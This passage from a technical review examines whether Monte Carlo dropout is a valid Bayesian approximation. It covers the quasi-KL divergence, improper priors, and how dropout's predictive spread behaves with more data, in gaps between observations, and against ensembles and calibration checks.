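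Ghahramani co-wrote both the original derivation and this critique. The original paper already included one repair, which uses narrow Gaussians of standard deviation δ. Gal proposed another in his thesis, restricting both q and the prior to the same finite grid so that the prior gives every grid point a positive probability.

Neither repair gives a meaningful value for the divergence. Take a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior, and let q be 0 or m with equal probability:

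| Repair | KL for m = 1 | KL for m = 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, δ = 0.01 | 3.66 | 4.41 | 0.75 |
| Noise, δ = 10⁻³³ | 75.04 | 75.79 | 0.75 |
| Grid, spacing 0.01 | 5.08 | 5.83 | 0.75 |
| Grid, spacing 10⁻³³ | 76.46 | 77.21 | 0.75 |

The values depend on δ or the grid spacing, but the difference between the values at m = 1 and m = 2 does not. Training m depends only on such differences, which here equal the differences in the weight decay term (p/2)m².

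Hron and colleagues proved that this holds generally. From each divergence they subtract a constant that grows without limit as the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, but that does not depend on q or the prior. Both repairs then converge to the same quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence:

QKL(q ‖ prior) = E_q[log q(w) − log prior(w)].

Here q(w) is the probability of a point, while prior(w) is still a density. In the example it is 0.48 for m = 1 and 1.23 for m = 2.

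The proof assumes that the prior has a continuous density and that q puts all its mass on a finite or countable set of points. A second theorem extends the noise repair to distributions on lines and planes, which covers Gaussian dropout with shared noise. A grid works less well for these distributions because the constant would also depend on the direction of the line, and training can rotate it.

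Gal's argument, in the thesis appendix *KL condition*, assumes long rows of weights and treats the difference between the two centres of q as a draw from a standard Gaussian. Hron and colleagues object that neither assumption is sure to hold, since training moves the centres, and their proof uses neither. Their result is enough for training the weights, because the usual dropout objective has the same gradient as the quasi-KL version.

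The quasi-KL divergence can also lead to sensible approximations. Hron and colleagues considered a Gaussian target and a q confined to a line through the target's centre. The best line follows the direction in which the target varies most, its first principal component. If the target has variance 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, the best q matches the variance of 4 in the first direction and has no variance in the second.

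### The objective is no longer a lower bound

L(q) is a lower bound on log p(data) only because the KL divergence cannot be negative. The quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so an objective that uses it may exceed log p(data).

This can happen even without data, when log p(data) is 0 under every prior. If q puts all its probability on w = 0 and the prior is Gaussian with variance v, the objective is −½ ln(2πv), which is −0.92 for v = 1, 1.38 for v = 0.01 and 3.69 for v = 0.0001. Maximising this objective over v would shrink the prior towards zero width, although no data support that choice.

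If a small amount of noise is kept, the bound still holds but is no longer useful. In the same example, the best prior standard deviation would be δ, perhaps 10⁻³³. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, warns that the bound becomes looser as δ shrinks, which causes trouble when one uses the bound to choose the prior length-scale. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why people usually have to choose prior settings by their performance on held-out data.

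The keep probability p raises a similar difficulty. *Deep Insights* reports an experiment with networks of four hidden layers of 1,024 units each. At a noise precision of τ = 50, the bound lay roughly between −21,900 and −21,500 per training point, while the test log likelihood was between −2.6 and −1.0 per point. Nearly all of the bound therefore came from terms unrelated to the fit. The bound still correlated strongly with the test log likelihood as p varied. At τ = 10, however, the bound was higher for p = 0.5 than for no dropout, although p = 0.5 gave worse test results. The correlation became positive again with 50 million training points, which reduced the influence of the KL term. Gal lists several possible explanations, including that p may be a parameter of the model rather than of the approximation.

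### The log-uniform prior gives no posterior

The log-uniform prior that Kingma and colleagues used for Gaussian dropout has a density proportional to 1/|w|, which integrates to infinity both near zero and in the tails. Such an improper prior can be harmless if its product with the likelihood has a finite integral.

Hron and colleagues proved that this generally fails for neural networks. Their proof assumes that the data have nonzero likelihood when some weight is exactly zero, and that the likelihood changes continuously as the weight moves away from zero. Standard networks meet both conditions. The likelihood then stays above some positive number in a small interval around zero. The prior has infinite area in that interval, so the product of the prior and the likelihood does too, and no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution.

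An obvious remedy is to truncate the prior so that |w| lies between two limits, A and B. Hron and colleagues tested this idea on logistic regression with one weight and a single observation, x = 1 and y = 1. The likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Its values at w and −w add up to 1, so the normalising constant is simply ln(B/A), and the posterior mean is

[2 ln cosh(B/2) − 2 ln cosh(A/2)] / ln(B/A).

When A is tiny and B is large, this is close to (B − 1.39)/ln(B/A). It depends heavily on both limits:

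| Lower limit A | Upper limit B | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 72 | 176 |
| 10⁻³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 6 × 10³⁵ | 5 × 10³⁶ |

Hron and colleagues show that as the limits widen, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how quickly A falls and B rises. The limits are therefore a substantive assumption about the weight. The last row uses roughly the range of single-precision numbers, a natural choice because Kingma and colleagues motivated the prior by the way computers store numbers. Double precision, with limits of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ and 10³⁰⁸, would raise the posterior mean to about 7 × 10³⁰⁴.

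Variational dropout still trains well because its objective avoids these infinities. For a Gaussian q with mean θ and variance σ², the KL term is an arbitrary constant plus a finite function of θ²/σ². *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which uses the method to remove weights from a network, sets the constant so that the term is zero for infinitely noisy weights. Hron and colleagues proved that the function always increases with θ²/σ², so it pushes weights towards zero and noise upwards. They interpret the method as maximum likelihood with a penalty. Under this interpretation, the penalty can be multiplied by any positive number, as Kingma and colleagues did when they divided it by 3, but the fitted variances no longer represent posterior uncertainty.

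Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, replied with a proper prior that gives the same objective. Each weight has a zero-mean Gaussian prior, whose variance they choose by maximising the lower bound. If q is Gaussian with mean θ and variance αθ², the best prior variance is (1 + α)θ², and the KL term becomes

½ log(1 + 1/α).

This does not depend on θ, so for a fixed α, training is the same as with Gaussian dropout. When the networks also learned α, the two priors gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, the error was 7.75% with the Gaussian prior and 8.08% with the log-uniform prior, and the standard deviations across runs were nearly 0.3 points.

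This removes the improper posterior, but the new prior depends on the data, separately for each weight. At α = 1, a trained weight of 3 gets a prior variance of 18, and a trained weight of 0.1 gets a prior variance of 0.02. The prior adapts to whatever weight fits the data best and never shrinks it. Kharitonov and colleagues also considered averaging over the unknown prior variances instead of choosing them. As the distribution over those variances becomes vaguer, the result again approaches the log-uniform prior. Their solution also requires independent noise for each weight, so it doesn't help when the weights leaving a unit share their noise.

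Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, derive the same penalty by giving each prior variance a uniform distribution between a and b. They describe the result as a full Bayesian justification for Gaussian dropout. However, they approximate the posterior for each variance by a single point and give its KL divergence from the uniform distribution as log(b − a). A point is not absolutely continuous with respect to a uniform distribution, so this divergence is undefined, and log(b − a) is the quasi-KL divergence. The hierarchical prior is proper, but the argument again relies on comparing a point with a density.

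### Point masses tied to one weight vector

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of q. If the learned weights are (3, 2) and each has its own mask, dropout puts all its probability on (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). With P weights there are 2ᴾ such points, and training can move them only by changing the single learned vector that generates them.

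They tested this on a regression problem with a known exact posterior. The true function was a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the observations had noise of standard deviation 0.25. Dropout gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible weight vectors, none of which was the true one, so the true model had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout, 3.19 for a Gaussian with independent weights, and 0.84 for the best Gaussian with correlated weights.

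These two results are weaker evidence than they appear. A Gaussian also gives every exact weight vector probability zero, and only its density there is positive. Le Folgoc and colleagues report a logarithm of 15.5 for the Gaussian with independent weights, which would be impossible for a probability. As for the infinite divergence, any finite set of points has one. A million draws from the exact posterior would have it too, yet their average would predict almost perfectly. (Variational inference minimises the divergence in the other direction, from q to the posterior, but that one is undefined here as well.)

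The location of the points is a better reason for concern. Draws from the exact posterior concentrate where its probability is high, whereas the masks fix the pattern of the dropout points in advance. Le Folgoc and colleagues note that dropout has many separate peaks even when the exact posterior has only one. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review, says that dropout cannot capture a posterior with several peaks. Both criticisms are right, because dropout's peaks need not be near the posterior's.

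A defender can reply that predictions matter, not weights, as Neal argued for priors. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a mixture of two point masses has positive variance, even though each point mass has none, and that the network passes this variance to its output. The reply is sound in principle, but it requires the predictions to be accurate.

We can check this exactly in linear regression. *Deep Insights* derives the dropout solution for Gaussian weights and noise, including the best value of p. Suppose there is one input, always equal to 1, so the prediction equals the weight. All 100 observations equal 1, and the prior and the noise both have variance 1.

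| Method | Mean prediction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dropout, p chosen by the objective | 0.99 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With p = 0.5, the mean is wrong and the spread is five times too wide. Choosing p to optimise the objective corrects the mean but removes nearly all the uncertainty. The chapter proves that the best p approaches 1 as the number of observations grows, as it should, but in this example 1 − p is already about 3 × 10⁻²² after 100 observations.

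In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted a GP and two small nonlinear networks to 15, 50 or 150 points from a one-dimensional function. One was a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled by a slow but accurate method, and the other used dropout at p = 0.85. The GP and the Bayesian network agreed on where uncertainty should rise, while dropout's spread was nearly the same everywhere. Djupskås et al. conclude that their results do not support the claimed equivalence in practice. But their dropout network used rectified units and their Bayesian network used hyperbolic tangents, so dropout was not approximating that network's posterior, and the comparison tests only whether dropout gives similar uncertainty.

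### Dropout as a different model

Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest interpreting dropout as a change to the model instead of an approximation to the original one. The new model applies a random mask to the weights, and each mask entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dropout then computes a point estimate of the weights and draws the masks from their prior.

This interpretation avoids several of the difficulties above. The masks have the same distribution in q as in the prior, so their KL divergence is zero, and a single estimate of the weights needs no divergence term. The average log likelihood over masks is then a true lower bound on the log likelihood of the model with masks, as in the spike-and-slab account of Nalisnick and colleagues. This interpretation also fits Gal's suggestion that p may belong to the model.

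The drawback is that dropout doesn't use the data to update the masks. In the earlier example with 100 observations and one shared mask, Bayes' rule made the input practically certain to be on, while dropout would still switch it off half the time. Le Folgoc and colleagues call dropout's treatment of the masks naive for this reason, and mention fitting a separate probability for each entry as an alternative.

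The original interpretation is still common in applied work. *Factorized axis convolutional gated recurrent unit with dynamic adaptive pooling* (2026), which predicts how long bearings will last, describes each dropout pass as a draw from a variational distribution and uses weight decay in place of the KL term. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, treats the predictions under different dropout masks as approximate draws from the posterior predictive distribution. Its benchmark uses 100 masks at p = 0.5.

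## What the spread of dropout predictions measures

Even if the variational derivation has gaps, the spread of a network's predictions across dropout masks could be a useful measure of uncertainty. It could rank predictions by reliability, with larger spreads where the errors are larger. It could be calibrated, so that about 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the prediction. Or it could match the exact posterior of a stated model. A method can have one of these properties without the others. Multiplying every spread by ten keeps the ranking but makes calibrated intervals far too wide. Giving every prediction the same spread can produce 95% coverage without ranking them. The exact posterior of a poor model may be badly calibrated.

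If the spread is to represent epistemic uncertainty, it should also fall as data accumulate and rise away from the data.

### The amount of data

In *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Ian Osband objected that dropout's spread does not shrink as data accumulate. A model with a single weight w shows the problem. It predicts rw, where the mask r is 1 with probability p = 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we fit it to N measurements of a quantity whose true value is 1, and that the measurements have noise of variance 1 and average 1. When r = 0, the error does not depend on w, so minimising the average squared error gives w = 1. The prediction is then 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for any N.

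This calculation does not depend on N, the number of measurements. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 measurements and 0.01 for 10,000. The spread of the dropout predictions matches it only when N is about 11.

The error matters if an agent uses the spread to make decisions. Suppose it chooses between this option, worth 1, and another that it knows to be worth 0.5. With Thompson sampling, it draws a mask and takes the option with the higher predicted value. One draw in ten gives a prediction of 0 for the first option, so the agent makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, however long it has been learning. With the exact posterior after 100 measurements, it would choose wrongly less than once in a million decisions.

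Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's analysis. They considered a sum of K masked weights that all converge to the same value. If the observations average ȳ, the variance over masks is

Kp(1 − p)ȳ² / (Kp − p + 1)².

This variance depends on the keep probability and the number of weights, but not on the number of observations or their noise. To check the formula, they trained a model with K = 500 on 3,200 values with mean 10. At p = 0.8 the formula gives a variance of 0.050. The measured variance was 0.058 when the noise had standard deviation 1, and 0.076 when it had standard deviation 10. The exact posterior variance of the mean would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, a hundredfold difference. They did not vary the number of observations in any experiment, so that part of the objection relies on the formula.

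The formula also makes the spread proportional to the size of the prediction. The spread would be about 15 times as large for a temperature of 293 kelvin as for the same temperature written as 20 degrees Celsius. Verdoja and Kyrki found the same scaling in small nonlinear networks without an output bias. When they added a bias and trained on a noisy constant, training set the bias to the constant and the weights to zero, so the spread vanished. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since later nonlinear layers can weaken the scaling.

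Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) make a more general version of the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that duplicating the whole data set leaves the trained dropout distribution unchanged, for any architecture and loss, because training minimises an average over the data, which duplication does not change. The result, which they call "somewhat contrived", assumes a fixed amount of weight decay, whereas under the variational derivation weight decay should become weaker as the number of data points N grows. In the one-weight example with a standard Gaussian prior, following this rule multiplies the spread by N/(N + 1), so more data make the spread slightly larger.

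### Learning the keep probability

The usual reply to Osband is to learn the dropout probability p during training, as Concrete Dropout does, so that the spread can shrink as data accumulate. This leaves open whether the spread shrinks at the right rate.

For linear regression, *Deep Insights* gives a formula for the objective with p included, using an approximation for the KL term. In the one-weight example, the p that minimises this objective satisfies

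log(p/(1 − p)) = N²/(2(N + 1)),

so for large N the dropout rate 1 − p is roughly exp(−N/2). If K identical units share the prediction instead and K is large, the condition is approximately

log(p/(1 − p)) = N/(2K²p²).

The table compares the resulting standard deviations. The exact posterior is for one unit, but with 1,000 units it is almost the same.

| Measurements | Exact posterior | One unit, p = 0.9 | One unit, p learned | 1,000 units, p learned |
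|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | practically 0 | 0.031 |

With one unit, learning p makes the spread collapse far too quickly, as noted earlier for 100 observations. Under dropout, the weight is either its learned value or zero, and the data soon make zero extremely implausible. The exact posterior is spread over values close to 1, such as 0.95 and 1.05, which dropout cannot represent.

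With K = 1,000 units, the spread hardly depends on the data. The noise from the separate masks averages out, so it reduces accuracy only slightly, while the entropy term in the objective favors p near 0.5. The best p begins to change only when the number of measurements, N, is comparable to K², which is one million here.

The earlier Concrete Dropout experiment on a noisy straight line shows a similar pattern in a real network, where the units are not identical. Gal and colleagues used layers of 1,024 units, and even with 10,000 observations no learned keep probability was above about 0.8. For a straight line, the exact posterior's standard deviation should fall about 32-fold between 10 and 10,000 observations. With fixed weights, the change in p would cut one layer's contribution to the spread by half at most. The spread did fall in their experiment, but any further reduction had to come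 from the weights. Osband and colleagues similarly argue that Concrete Dropout in general improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, with no guarantee about how fast.

### Image classifiers with a fixed keep probability

In large classifiers, the spread of dropout predictions can shrink with more data even when p is fixed. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the CIFAR training images, with p = 0.8 and p = 0.5. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is zero when every dropout mask gives the same probabilities. The uncertainty fell approximately as a power of the number of training images. They also found power laws for deep ensembles and sampled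 posteriors.

Osband's objection therefore does not describe every network, but a falling spread does not show that masks track the posterior. In a classifier with two classes, let π be the predicted probability of the first class, and suppose that masks shift its log-odds with a small variance v. The measure used by Rosso and colleagues is then approximately

½ × v × π(1 − π).

If more data make the predictions more confident, π(1 − π) falls, and so does the measured uncertainty, even if the masks disturb the log-odds as much as before. This may explain part of the trend.

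The direction of the trend also depended on the training method. When Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still fit well after small changes, the measured epistemic uncertainty rose with the amount of data.

In networks from 12 million to 60 million weights, epistemic uncertainty grew with size under a variational method that fits a Gaussian to the weights, but not under dropout. Rosso and colleagues suspect that this reflects a limitation of dropout as an inference method. In vision transformers, epistemic uncertainty under dropout shrank with size, as different masks gave increasingly similar predictions. This resembles the vanishing variance in wide networks described earlier, although that theorem covers a much simpler case.

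Their test on the language model Phi-2 used a different method, fitting a Gaussian to a small set of weights added for fine-tuning. The uncertainty did not change with the amount of fine-tuning data, probably because the model had already seen so much text in pretraining. Applying Monte Carlo dropout at prediction time to a language model trained without dropout would measure the model's sensitivity to missing units, but the variational derivation would not apply, because it describes training with dropout.

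### Gaps between observations

Epistemic uncertainty should rise in a gap between two groups of observations. In the earlier GP example, with noise-free observations at 0 and 2, the variance is zero at both points and 0.35 midway between them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that dropout cannot produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units if it drops hidden units but not inputs.

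The proof is short. For trained output weights wᵢ, the earlier formula for the variance over masks becomes

((1 − p)/p) × [w₁²h₁(x)² + … + w_K²h_K(x)²], with hᵢ(x) = max(0, aᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Along a straight line through the input space, each hᵢ is typically zero up to some point and then rises linearly, or the reverse. Its square is flat on one side and a parabola on the other, so it is convex, meaning it never curves downwards. The variance is a sum of these squares with positive coefficients, so it is also convex. Between any two points, a convex function cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. So if the variance is zero at 0 and at 2, it is zero everywhere between them.

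This holds for all possible weights, so a better optimiser, a different prior or another value of p would not help. It does depend on using rectified units. A unit that responds only to inputs inside the gap could raise the variance there, but no observation would make its output weight large, and weight decay would shrink it towards zero.

The restriction doesn't apply to the exact posterior because its output weights are correlated. Its predictive variance includes terms of the form Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)hᵢ(x)hⱼ(x), and negative terms can cancel the positive ones at the observations but not in the gap. Dropout's variance lacks these terms because its masks are independent. Foong and colleagues proved a similar but weaker restriction for variational inference with independent Gaussian weights.

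They then trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. A GP and a network with slowly sampled weights gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at the observed points. Dropout was equally confident in both places.

### Deeper networks

This restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that such a network with dropout can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function, as closely as desired, on a bounded region. The idea is simplest with Gaussian weights. One unit in the second layer computes the desired mean, apart from a constant, and has a nearly fixed output weight. Another computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. Dropout doesn't allow individual weights to be fixed this way, so the proof is longer, but the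 result holds for any p between 0 and 1.

The result does not extend to networks that also drop inputs, however deep they are. Suppose two points differ in only one input. When the mask removes that input, both points have the same output distribution, whose mean cannot equal both points' overall means if those differ. The variances at the two points therefore sum to at least (1 − p)/2 times the squared difference between the overall means. With p = 0.9 and means of 0 and 1, at least one point has a standard deviation of about 0.16 or more, regardless of the amount of data.

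Even when a good approximation exists, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues compared dropout with the GP limit at 300 points along a line through both clusters. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started some networks from weights that already gave the right mean and variance, training on the usual objective removed the extra uncertainty between the clusters, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

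They tested the practical consequences on data from a naval propulsion system, with 14 inputs. They trained each model on five labelled points, then repeatedly added the label of the point where its predictive variance was largest, until they had added 50. The table compares the resulting test error with the error from choosing points at random. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1.

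| Hidden layers | GP, largest variance | GP, random | Dropout, largest variance | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

For the GP, choosing by variance cut the error by about two thirds, but for dropout with one hidden layer it tripled the error. As Osband's objection would suggest, the dropout network's variance did not fall in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the method kept choosing points there. With three layers, choosing by variance reduced the error by about a tenth. Foong and colleagues picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, and they note that earlier studies often found improvements over random choice.

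### A regression test with a gap

In the comparison described earlier of dropout with a GP and a sampled Bayesian network, Djupskås and colleagues examined the same problem in networks with two hidden layers, where no theorem prevents the variance from rising in a gap. They generated data from sin(4x) plus a random quadratic function, for x between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out all training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had 32 units in each hidden layer.

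All three methods fitted the true function better as the data increased from 15 to 150 points, but only the 95% intervals of the GP and the sampled network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. When the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.05 to 0.2, dropout's intervals widened but were still nearly the same width everywhere.

Training from four random starting points gave noticeably different mean predictions, with squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the same flat spread. Pooling the predictions from several starting points gave intervals that widened in the gap, much like those of the GP. The variance of the pooled predictions is the variance over masks, averaged across starting points, plus the variance of the mean predictions across starting points. The first part was nearly constant, so most of the extra width in the gap must have come from the second, which makes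 the pooled result better evidence for ensembles than for dropout.

A second test used two inputs and a circular hole in the data. The GP's variance was higher in the hole, while dropout's was constant even though its errors there were large. Djupskås and colleagues trained the GP on 500 points and the network on 10,000 because they wanted both to fit the training data about equally well.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions because it used artificial functions and small networks. It also fixed p at 0.85, so it does not test learned keep probabilities. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before rejecting the method altogether. Still, the flat spread in the gap agrees with what Foong and colleagues found with different data and networks.

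Later work sometimes misreports the comparison. Djupskås and colleagues sampled the posterior and did not use variational inference, but *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites the comparison as evidence that variational inference with Gaussian weights gives more uncertainty away from the data. Foong and colleagues did test this variational method and found that it was overconfident between clusters too.

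### Ensembles

The most common alternative to Monte Carlo dropout is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Disagreement between the networks is the measure of uncertainty. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard. Their reason is that separately trained networks can reach quite different sets of weights that all fit the data, whereas dropout masks produce variations on a single set.

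*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes the family of dropout distributions as crude and says that it often leads to too little epistemic uncertainty, compared with sampling or more flexible variational methods. But dropout can also give too much uncertainty. In the one-weight example with p = 0.9, its spread is 30 times too large after 10,000 measurements.

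An ordinary ensemble doesn't give the posterior either. In the one-weight example without dropout, every network would converge to the same weight, so the spread would be zero after a single measurement. Osband and colleagues proved that a modified ensemble gives the exact posterior in linear regression with Gaussian noise. Each member trains on observations with fresh noise added, and the penalty pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In the example, a member's weight is the sum of its N noisy observations and its prior draw, divided by N + 1. The variance of this weight across members is 1/(N + 1), which is the posterior variance. The result is not exact for nonlinear networks.

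The main drawback of ensembles is that training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Researchers still use Monte Carlo dropout as an alternative that needs less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) lists it among the most common methods, along with ensembles and variational inference.

*Evidential Deep Regression for Universal Density Functional Theory Hamiltonian Models* (2026) compares four dropout passes at p = 0.9 with an ensemble of four networks that predict the electronic properties of materials. A standard deviation estimated from four Gaussian draws is typically off by about 40%, compared with about 10% for 50 draws. Ranking individual predictions by the spread of four passes would therefore be noisy even if the underlying spread were a perfect measure of uncertainty.

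### Ranking errors

The spread of dropout predictions can help identify a classifier's likely errors without measuring lack of data. With two classes, if masks shift the log-odds with standard deviation 0.5, the predicted probability π has a standard deviation of about 0.5 × π(1 − π). This is 0.125 when π = 0.5 and 0.024 when π = 0.95. If the classifier's probabilities are reasonable, its error rate is also highest near π = 0.5, so the spread is largest where errors are most common. But the probability from a single pass without dropout would give the same ranking, so a test of whether masks add information has to compare the spread with that probability.

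Image classifiers seem to have the same problem. Rosso and colleagues cite two studies that found estimates of epistemic uncertainty to be correlated with estimates of the noise inherent in the data. A blurred image and an unfamiliar one may therefore get similar estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although more training data would help only with the unfamiliar one.

In regression, one test of ranking was favourable but very small. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained a transformer on 85 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a barrier and tested it on five more. The network learned its own keep probabilities, which ended between about 0.86 and 0.92. The table shows the error of each test run and the average width of its uncertainty band over 50 masks.

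| Test run | Error | Average band width |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 3.35% | 14.33 mm |
| 16 | 3.82% | 14.49 mm |
| 5 | 4.86% | 12.56 mm |
| 33 | 4.99% | 14.12 mm |
| 83 | 5.50% | 15.27 mm |

Chavare emphasises that the widest band belongs to the least accurate run. The other four runs do not follow this pattern, since the two most accurate have wider bands than the next two. The rank correlation between band width and error over all five runs is only 0.2.

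### Calibration

The same experiment gives a better result for calibration. The true displacement stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction at all 101 time steps in all five runs. Well-calibrated bands would contain it about 95% of the time, so these were slightly too wide. Chavare also trained an ensemble of ten networks and reports that it was more accurate than dropout but less well calibrated.

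However, successive time steps of one crash are closely related, so this is closer to five test cases than to 505. The learned keep probabilities also depended on a constant chosen by hand. Chavare's objective includes an entropy term that pulls p towards 0.5, and this term is multiplied by 0.001. A larger constant would have lowered the keep probabilities and probably widened the bands. In the variational derivation, the width of the layer and the number of observations determine the strength of this term.

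Other methods also replace one setting with another. *Rate-In* (2024), for example, adjusts the dropout rate at prediction time until the masks remove a chosen amount of information. In tests on artificial data, its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant keep probability of 0.9. The final rate depended on the chosen amount of information but not on the starting rate.

Calibration can also vary between networks trained on the same data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout with two convolutional networks on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The more accurate network was clearly overconfident, while the other was better calibrated. The earlier studies they review also had mixed results. In one, on estimating the direction of a signal, dropout's intervals contained the true value less often than required. In another, on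 soil samples unlike the training data, dropout gave wider and more reliable intervals than bootstrapping, which trains models on resampled data.

If the spread has the wrong size, one can correct it with held-out data. Ruijs and colleagues compare dropout with conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set the size of its prediction sets. One can also combine the two by dividing each held-out error by the dropout spread at that input and finding the value that 95% of these ratios stay below. If that value is 3.1, the intervals extend 3.1 spreads on either side of each prediction. With enough held-out cases, these intervals will cover about 95% of new outcomes, provided the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

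This works even if the spread is unrelated to a posterior. But the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and a single factor cannot change how the inputs rank by spread. If the spread is the same inside a gap as outside it, as in the experiment by Djupskås and colleagues, the corrected intervals will have the same width in both places, so they will tend to be too wide where data are plentiful and too narrow in the gap.
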